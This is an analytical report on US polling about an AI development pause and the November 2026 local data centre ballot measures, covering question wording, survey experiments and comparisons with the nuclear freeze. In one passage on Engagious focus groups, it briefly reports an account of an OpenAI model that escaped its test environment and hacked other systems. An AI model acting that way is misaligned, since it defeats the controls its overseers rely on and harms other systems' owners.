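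The 51% of adults who worry about job loss and the 51% who are pessimistic may not be the same people. The overlap could be anywhere from 2% to 51% of adults, and would be about 26% (0.51 × 0.51) if the two attitudes were unrelated. A cross-tabulation, which compares the answers of worried and unworried respondents, can measure the actual overlap. It would very likely show that worried people are more pessimistic, but not that fear of job loss caused their pessimism.

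A third attitude could produce both. Distrust of technology companies is a good candidate, since Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Imagine a population in which half the people distrust these companies. Among those who do, 70% worry about their household's jobs and 70% are pessimistic about AI. Among everyone else, both shares are 30%. Within each half, worry about jobs has no effect on pessimism at all. The share of the whole population with both attitudes is

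0.5 × (0.7 × 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.29

Half the population is worried about jobs, and 29% is both worried and pessimistic about AI, so 58% of worried people are pessimistic (0.29 ÷ 0.5), compared with 42% of people who are not worried. A cross-tabulation would show this 16-point gap even though easing people's fears about work would not make any of them more optimistic about AI.

Dislike of AI could also lead to worry about jobs. Someone who already dislikes AI may read more bad news about it and start to worry about a spouse's job. And people who are pessimistic about AI's effects on society do not necessarily support a pause. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. But he expected the technology to keep evolving and said he could do nothing to control it.

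Differences between the parties give some evidence that job fear is not the main reason people think AI is developing too fast. Democratic and Republican workers were about equally concerned about their own jobs in Quinnipiac's March poll, yet in September Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. Fear for one's own job can hardly explain that gap, though it could still influence opinion within each party.

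The pattern by age is similar but less clear. Adults under 30 were the most worried about jobs in their household in YouGov's May poll. But in its poll three weeks later, 45% of adults under 45 expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 32% a negative one. Among older adults, 31% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. Younger people may see AI as both a useful tool and a threat to their careers.

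Respondents to a Future of Life Institute poll rated human extinction, the weakening of humanity and the concentration of power highest among reasons for not developing advanced AI. The poll covered AI at or above the level of human experts, which brings catastrophe to mind, so it may understate how much jobs matter to people who want a pause on today's systems.

A better test would be a split-sample experiment, in which researchers remind a randomly chosen half of respondents about job losses before asking everyone about a pause. Any difference in support beyond chance would be an effect of the reminder.

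## How wording and information change the answers

Small changes in wording seem to make little difference to support for an AI pause. When YouGov tried three versions of a question in April 2023, support stayed between 58% and 61%. Mentioning a serious drawback could matter much more. In 1982, 72% of Americans backed a freeze on nuclear weapons, but only 30% backed one that would give the Soviet Union an advantage. No pollster seems to have published a similar question about an AI pause that China would ignore.

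### Whether warnings about jobs change policy views

Most researchers who have tested whether a reminder about job losses changes support for policies other than an AI pause found little or no effect, but nobody seems to have tested whether it raises support for a pause.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three early experiments of this kind. Reading that automation was the bigger threat to jobs did not change people's views on immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The warnings also did not raise support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) also found no average effect among Americans.

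Both researchers did this work before most people had used a chatbot, so the threat may have seemed remote. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether a closer date would make people take the threat more seriously. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no forecast.

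Shorter timelines did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, the policy closest to a pause. The three groups given forecasts were, taken together, more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but they backed much the same policies. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people found that forecast more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. A forecast of job losses within two years might be easier to believe now than in early 2024.

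The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample and did find an effect. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three randomly chosen groups each read one statement by a fictitious politician, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. A control group read nothing. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points.

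| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%. Fear for jobs may not explain the whole increase, because the statement also promised policies to protect workers. Some people may have responded to a politician's call for action.

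The extra demand for action did not favour any particular policy. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The nine policies offered did not include a halt. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, and the differences between the groups had disappeared.

Seeing AI do one's own job may affect opinions more than reading about the economy. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of AI doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for redistribution.

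Using AI may have a different effect. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 UK participants use generative AI. Those participants came to see the technology more positively and felt no more at risk, but became more supportive of progressive social policy.

Fear for jobs may still matter. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a reminder gives them little new information, and the fear may have shaped their policy views long before the experiment. But the results suggest that organisers cannot win many new supporters for a freeze just by repeating that AI will destroy jobs.

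### How a question can raise support for a pause

People's tendency to agree with any statement may have affected CivicScience's results on jobs, and it can also raise support for policies. It may have done so in the 2024 study *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, in which 37.2% of respondents agreed with granting legal rights to sentient robots and AIs. Many of them may have meant it, but it seems unlikely that so many had already thought the question through.

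Researchers can reduce the effect of people agreeing out of politeness by pairing opposite statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes one statement supporting government regulation that slows down AI development and another opposing it. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers reverse the scores on the second. If someone with no real opinion politely answers 5 to both, the second score becomes 3 and the average is 4, the neutral midpoint.

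The correction in that study is only partial. Its measure of support for slowing AI includes a third statement, in favour of public campaigns, that has no opposing statement to balance it. The polite respondent would therefore score (5 + 5 + 3)/3 ≈ 4.3. All three statements in the measure of support for banning advanced AI favour a ban, so the same person would score 5 and look like a mild supporter.

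This tendency to agree probably adds less to support in the pause polls, because most of them ask whether people support or oppose the idea, which makes both answers seem acceptable. People also don't agree with every statement. In Toscano and Stone's survey (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 32% of voters agreed and 31% disagreed that developing AI is a moral obligation, a statement by Marc Andreessen that was shown without his name.

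People can support a conditional pause mainly because they want the condition. In the Verasight poll, respondents who wanted regulation but had no view on a pause could express that only by saying yes to a pause "until stronger regulations are in place". The Future of Life Institute's condition, that AI be proven safe, is also hard to reject because few people want to say that unsafe AI should go ahead.

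But a pause can win a majority without such a condition. In the plainest version of YouGov's April 2023 question, 58% supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The proposal was mild, though, because it covered only some AI development and would end after six months.

Crediting a proposal to experts, as Verasight did, may also raise support. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. In YouGov's later experiment, one group read about the letter, another read about the letter and an opposing view, and a third read neither. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then polled 2,444 adults, telling them that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not.

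| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read first | Support a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 20,810 adults | The technology leaders' letter | 69% |
| YouGov experiment | Nothing | 58% |
| YouGov experiment | The letter | 61% |
| YouGov experiment | The letter and an opposing view | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% |

In the experiment, support was 3 points higher among people who read about the letter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with 350 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points. Support differed more between YouGov's two polls (69% and 61%), even though respondents in both had read about the letter, so who happened to answer may have mattered more than whether the question mentioned experts.

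The choice of expert could matter too. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants used a dial to record their reactions to a script. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. This account was far more persuasive, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new example.

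Leaving out the case against a pause is a more serious flaw. Verasight's question mentions no drawbacks, and Rethink Priorities found lower support when it mentioned opponents. But Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause (51/76), compared with 74% in the version of YouGov's question that gave both views (60/81). The two pollsters also recruited their samples differently. Both mentioned that some people opposed a pause, which is much less persuasive than naming a specific drawback, such as a medical treatment arriving three years late.

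Offering a "not sure" option usually lowers support, because some people would otherwise say yes without much thought. In Verasight's poll, 17% chose it. If all of them had opposed the pause, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents 67% to 33%. Rethink Priorities' result is less secure, because supporters would have led by only 51% to 49% if everyone who was neutral or unsure had opposed the pause.

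### China, lost benefits and party labels

Opponents of a pause often argue that China would overtake the United States. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, polled people on AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points, to 33%.

This is a much bigger shift than any in YouGov's experiment, but the design is weaker. The same people answered twice, so some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster wanted to hear. A control group that answered twice without hearing about China would have shown how many. Two-thirds of respondents still didn't choose the fastest option.

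Other polls suggest that most voters will accept some loss of competitiveness in exchange for safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep the American lead, so they cared about the lead they were willing to risk.

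Some poll questions make the choice between caution and speed too easy, because hardly anyone wants to be careless. The Deep View's *Despite global pressure, Americans want the tech industry to slow down* reports that in a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, 75% of both Republicans and Democrats preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. A question that had people weigh a few months of extra testing against falling behind China would probably produce a closer result.

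These polls also asked about rules, which would let American companies keep working on AI. A halt would be a bigger concession, because Chinese companies could catch up while American ones were paused. Many people who would give up some of the American lead for rules might not do so for a pause.

An international agreement would address part of this objection. Some conservative men in Engagious' focus groups feared that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same, and most of these men supported a binding agreement. But in the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with one.

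The loss of medical advances might worry people more than slower economic growth. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 19% expected a positive effect on the economy. Toscano and Stone found that 38% of voters agreed and 18% disagreed with Sam Altman's argument that faster scientific progress from AI would bring enormous gains in quality of life. This was the most popular of the pro-AI statements they tested.

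Engagious' participants, in contrast, did not believe many of the claims in a script about AI's benefits. The script promised exponential improvements in health, food production and the economy, which may have been too much to be believable. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so it had less reason to give the other side its best arguments. An advertisement about a single patient waiting for a drug could be more persuasive.

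Naming a politician could also affect support for a pause. Pollsters could test this directly by describing the Sanders–Casar bill to all respondents but naming Sanders to only a random half of them.

The closest experiment is in Toscano and Stone's survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Each respondent heard about a candidate in their district who was randomly made a Democrat or a Republican and given one of three positions on AI. Candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters, and each group responded well to candidates of its own party who took that position. Liability for harm to children is much easier for a Republican to support than a halt proposed by a democratic socialist.

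### What happened to support for the nuclear freeze

AI campaigners invoke the nuclear freeze, so polls about it are a useful guide to what might happen when opponents attack the idea of an AI pause. The defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed the freeze in 1980 to bind both the United States and the Soviet Union. Lovely quotes her prediction: "Such a proposal would attract overwhelming popular support."

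Americans' support for a nuclear freeze in 1982 depended on its terms. *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (The Christian Science Monitor, June 1982) reported a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72% supported freezing US and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their present levels. Only 30% supported a freeze if it would give the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength. At least 42% therefore wanted a freeze but not one that left the Soviets ahead. Their answers were consistent because the two questions described different policies.

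Verification also mattered. Most evangelicals in a Gallup poll for the National Association of Evangelicals approved of President Reagan's nuclear policies, but the poll also found "latent support for a verified freeze", according to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*. On several key questions, between a quarter and a third of evangelicals had no opinion, about 10 points more than among the general public, even though nuclear weapons were one of the most prominent issues of the decade.

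Nuclear freeze campaigners had prepared for the question of whether a freeze would give the Soviets an advantage. New Jersey's 1982 referendum asked voters whether they supported a "mutual" freeze, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. A television advertisement for Proposition 12, California's freeze measure, asked how the United States could stop building bombs "if we can't trust the Russians". It answered that the two countries' leaders should sit down and work out a way to stop, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*.

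The strategy worked in referendums on a nuclear freeze. In 1982, about 30% of American voters considered freeze measures, in ten states and 37 cities and counties, and New Jersey's passed in every county. In 1980, 59% of voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts had approved a freeze, in places that Reagan carried. These voters had often heard both sides before they decided, so their support is better evidence than a poll answer given in a few seconds. But they were voting for a mutual freeze, and the results did not bind the president.

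Reagan's attacks may have damaged the nuclear freeze movement's reputation. In October 1982 he called its supporters "sincere, honest" but said other people had inspired it. In a poll for Time after the November votes, 32% thought the movement was a genuine grassroots campaign, down from 38% in June, and 54% thought it mostly involved habitual protesters. The share who thought the United States had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself fell from 71% in October to 59%.

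An AI pause has a similar weakness. Both proposals are easy to understand and popular when described in general terms, but both leave open what a rival power would do. Common Dreams reported 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill. If that support fell in the same proportion when people learned that China would gain an advantage, it would drop to about 28% (68 × 30/72).

The actual drop in support could be smaller, because losing a lead in AI may sound less dangerous than a Soviet nuclear advantage did in 1982, especially to people who think AI itself is the danger. A Soviet advantage then meant a greater risk of nuclear attack, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said a nuclear freeze would invite one.

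The fall could also be larger. Forsberg proposed a mutual freeze from the start, while the walkout's slogan leaves out other countries, and a US law would not by itself bind Chinese companies. A nuclear freeze would not have changed most voters' daily lives, but an AI pause would delay products that many of them use. It could also cost some investors and employees a lot of money, so opponents would have arguments against it and the means to advertise them.

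### How much of the support comes from wording

Critics have good reasons to think that polls on an AI pause overstate support. The questions usually describe the purpose of a pause without its drawbacks, and many respondents have never had to think about the tradeoff. The Deep View reports that in 2024 Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, concluded from its polling that people did not see stopping AI development as an option. When the institute offered safety standards as an alternative in 2026, only 21% preferred an outright ban.

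Defenders of the polls can reply that organisations with and without a stake in the result found a majority in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The majority also remained when YouGov removed the letter or added an opposing view. Rethink Priorities' result was the least favourable of these, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. 13% of the public would have to switch from support to opposition to erase that 26-point lead, and none of the changes in YouGov's experiment had an effect close to that size.

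The majority for a short or conditional pause is too consistent across polls to be explained by wording alone or by one pollster's mistake. But the polls could all share the same mistake. None of them described a pause that China ignored or one that delayed a medical treatment, and a pause with clear drawbacks might not have majority support.

Telling a survey that you support a pause also takes almost no effort. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample did. Signing meant opening another website at the end of the survey, which will have put off some sincere participants. AI also ranks low among voters' priorities, even for many who think it could be catastrophic. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*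 (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

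## Data centre moratoriums in polls and at the ballot box

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, and supporters of restrictions won nearly every contest. None of the measures would have paused AI development. The results show that opposition to data centres can last through an election campaign, but most opponents object to the effects on their own area, and many don't expect AI to harm the country.

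### Opposition to data centres nearby

In March 2026, 71% of adults opposed building a data centre for AI in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favour, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people by random phone dialling from March 2 to 18, with a margin of error of 4 points. The full question wording is in Gallup (2026). In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

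The comparison with nuclear power is slightly unfair to data centres, because Gallup described the plant as a way to provide electricity and the data centre as a way to support AI. People may accept a nuclear plant because they need the power but see no similar benefit in a data centre.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of adult citizens opposed new data centres in their area in a survey run from June 16 to July 19, up from 49% in February and March. Support fell from 21% to 14%. The later survey had 1,320 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the 12-point rise in opposition.

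Last spring, 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in Gallup's survey, compared with 49% in Annenberg's. The figures differ because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed one. Among people who took a side, 72% were opposed in Gallup's survey (71/98) and 70% in Annenberg's (49/70). By the summer, the equivalent Annenberg figure had risen to 81%.

Other polls had similar results. In late August, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed data centre construction in their community, while 51% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good (YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026)). Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in October that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January.

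These opinions have changed quickly and may not be settled. In June, few people said they knew a lot about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026).

### Why people object

In April, Gallup asked a separate sample to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about higher utility bills or other costs. Only a minority raised concerns about AI itself.

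Jobs came up mainly as an argument for data centres. Among people who wanted one in their area, 55% mentioned job opportunities. The walkout's organisers used jobs to argue for a freeze on AI, but in a town considering a data centre, jobs can help the developer's case.

Annenberg's results for people who use AI a lot are the best evidence that opposition to data centres is different from opposition to AI.

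| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to affect the US negatively | Oppose data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Dislike of AI does not seem to have been the main reason people opposed data centres. Heavy AI users and people who never used it differed by 25 points on AI's effect on the country but by only 4 points on data centres. Among heavy users, 60% opposed a data centre nearby and 29% expected AI to harm the country, so at least 31% opposed one without expecting that harm. Opposition to data centres also rose while general views of AI in Annenberg's surveys held steady.

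*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that support for statewide data centre moratoriums softens if AI companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. This suggests that some of this support comes from concern about those effects rather than a desire to stop AI.

It is less clear which local concern matters most. In Gallup's March survey, 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed a data centre, compared with 52% of those who did not. The gap was much smaller between people who worried about the cost and supply of energy (73%) and those who did not (65%). Electricity bills may have mattered more by November, after months of campaign advertising about them.

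Dislike of AI may still add to the opposition. In Annenberg's survey, adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70%, and other polls found that their views of AI had worsened the most. But in March, Gallup found no meaningful difference by age.

### State pauses and bills in Congress

New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres by the time Annenberg published its summer results. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved a one-year statewide moratorium on new projects, which Politico called the first of its kind. The Democrat who won the Texas governorship in November campaigned on a hard line against data centres, as did the winners in Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

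Maine's legislature passed a moratorium too, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported that communities across the country then turned to local ballot measures. It also described a proposed statewide ballot measure in Ohio that would ban data centres that need 25 megawatts or more, roughly the average electricity use of 20,000 homes.

In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill for a data centre moratorium, which Congress had not passed by the election. A much weaker bill, which would have asked states to consider whether to stop data centres from raising power bills, passed the House in September but not the Senate.

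### The November 3 ballot measures

The first local referendum on data centres appears to have been in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town of roughly 12,000 people, where residents voted in April 2026 to require voter approval for tax incentives. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the campaign. By November, six places had voted on data centres, and the side favouring limits had won in all of them.

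CNBC counted 41 local data centre measures on ballots in ten states on November 3, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described them all as restrictions, but 13 asked voters to allow or endorse data centres. The table uses the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

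| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | All passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centres only | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Both passed |
| Voter approval for certain developments | 2 | Both passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Both passed |
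| Non-binding statement in favour of data centres | 7 | All failed |
| Rezoning, land use or a developer's agreement | 6 | All failed |
| Review of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Only three of the measures were moratoriums, all in Maine. Most of the others that passed were bans, which go further because they have no end date. Nine measures were non-binding, so the local government could legally ignore the result.

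Other counts are higher. Fortune counted 45 measures, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47, with Harwood again the only exception. Some of the difference comes from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and pauses.

Most of the results were lopsided. Across Lundry's 47 measures and roughly 260,000 votes, 73% of votes were for restriction, and median support per measure was 77%. Support averaged 81% in advisory votes, 79% in votes on a specific project, 78% for complete bans and 74% for moratoriums and pauses. Moratoriums are milder than bans but did slightly worse, possibly because all the moratorium votes were in Maine.

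Wording seems to have made some difference. In the 38 measures that used the words "data center" on the ballot, the restrictive side averaged 76%, compared with 64% in the other nine. Harwood is responsible for much of this gap. If the averages count each measure equally, leaving Harwood out raises the second figure to about 69%:

(9 × 64 − 24) / 8 = 69

The remaining gap of 7 points could easily come from differences between the towns.

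### The vote in Harwood

Harwood has about 940 residents and lies 10 miles from Fargo, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). In September 2025 its city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that the Texas company Applied Digital could build a multibillion-dollar data centre. Some residents objected to the expected noise, water use, electricity bills and traffic.

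The November measure would have changed how the city approves large industrial projects. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, lists its main requirements:

- an independent professional review of a project's technical information
- more information for the public
- at least one public hearing
- written findings, backed by "substantial" evidence, before the city could approve the project

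The measure failed 325 to 105, with 76% voting against it. The 430 votes equal 46% of the town's population, including children. If three in four residents are adults, adult turnout was about 61%, which is high for a local question, though this one shared a ballot with the midterms.

Headlines overstated the result by describing it as a vote in favour of data centres. The measure would not have stopped any project or applied to Applied Digital's existing development. It also covered other large industry, so a resident who disliked data centres could have voted no to avoid driving away a factory. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, also rejected the idea that the result was a simple referendum on data centres. Residents who had campaigned for the measure blamed the opposing campaign for its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*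 (2026).

Harwood was the industry's only win of the night, and even there, voters had not clearly endorsed a data centre.

### How much the votes add to the polls

Like the nuclear freeze referendums, these votes are in one respect much better evidence than a poll. People who reject a data centre may give up tax revenue and construction work, while most polls on an AI pause don't mention any downside. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% voted to reject the village's deal for two data centres and a gas plant.

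The ballot results also fit the national polls closely. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% were opposed, 14% were in favour and 25% were neither. Voters have no neutral option once they decide to answer a ballot question. If the neutral group split evenly, the result would be

61% + 25% / 2 = 73.5%

which is almost exactly the 73% that voted for restriction in November. The match is partly luck, because the measures differed and opinion had probably moved since July. But it suggests that people who tell pollsters they oppose local data centres mean it.

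The votes are weaker evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. About 260,000 votes were cast, roughly one for every thousand US adults, and about half of the measures were in Ohio. Questions usually reach a local ballot because residents have collected signatures or a council has responded to a dispute, so the results largely exclude towns that welcomed a data centre or never received a proposal.

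Some of the decisions also had little practical effect. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents forced a vote on four rezonings covering about 546 acres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% still voted to overturn the rezonings. By then, the vote could prevent a future project on that land but was no longer stopping a developer who was ready to build.

The biggest problem is treating these votes as evidence of support for a freeze on AI. Residents of a town that bans data centres avoid the noise and the demand on the local grid, but they can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere. A voter could reasonably support such a ban but oppose a pause on AI development, which would make everyone wait for better medical tools or cheaper software.

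Conversely, someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs or escape human control might vote against a local data centre because it is the only part of the industry on the ballot. The vote totals don't show which voters had these fears and which were worried about their wells. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the concerns, and Lundry concluded that voters were reacting to their bills and not to the technology. Given Gallup's and Annenberg's findings, Lundry is probably right about most voters, though bills were only one of several local complaints.

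### AI and data centres in the midterms

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, was very low for AI in pre-midterm polls that let voters choose only one issue. It was much higher for data centres in exit polls, which interview people who have just voted.

| Poll, autumn 2026 | What voters answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
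| NBC News | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the US | 3% chose AI |
| Exit polls | How much data centres mattered to their vote | Over half called them a major factor or more |

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports the New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos results. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports the NBC News result.

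These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 22% named the economy as the most important issue, and AI or data centres tied for 19th place. The exit-poll question also reminded people of data centres, so someone who had barely thought about them might still call them a major factor. The exit poll shows that many voters cared about data centres, but not that the issue changed their vote.

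CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) suggests that opposition to data centres often did not change how people voted. Most Republicans who voted opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose the centres.

Politico's October poll has similar limits. 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data centre, and 36% said the same of a Republican. The 47% may include loyal Democrats who would have voted for their party's candidate anyway. Also, 46% did not know where their own House candidate stood.

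Campaigns evidently thought the issue of data centres could win votes. Politico counted 579 advertisements that mentioned data centres in close races for Congress and governor. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him.

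It is hard to tell how much this helped. Reason argued that voters punished Trump's party for his support of data centres, but acknowledged that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to use the issue, which would produce that pattern even if the advertisements worked. Reason suggested that many Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to attack.

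One poll after the election gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, which has an interest in the result. The advantage also doesn't show that data centres decided anyone's vote. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue.

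The day after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. This is the most plausible reading, because Democrats won by wide margins in many states, and a general turn against Trump and high prices explains that more easily than AI does. AI could still have contributed through electricity bills and jobs, which voters may have counted as economic concerns.

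The results could slow AI development even if few voters intended that. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Companies could move some projects to other states or countries, but a delay on that scale would limit the computing power available for training new models.
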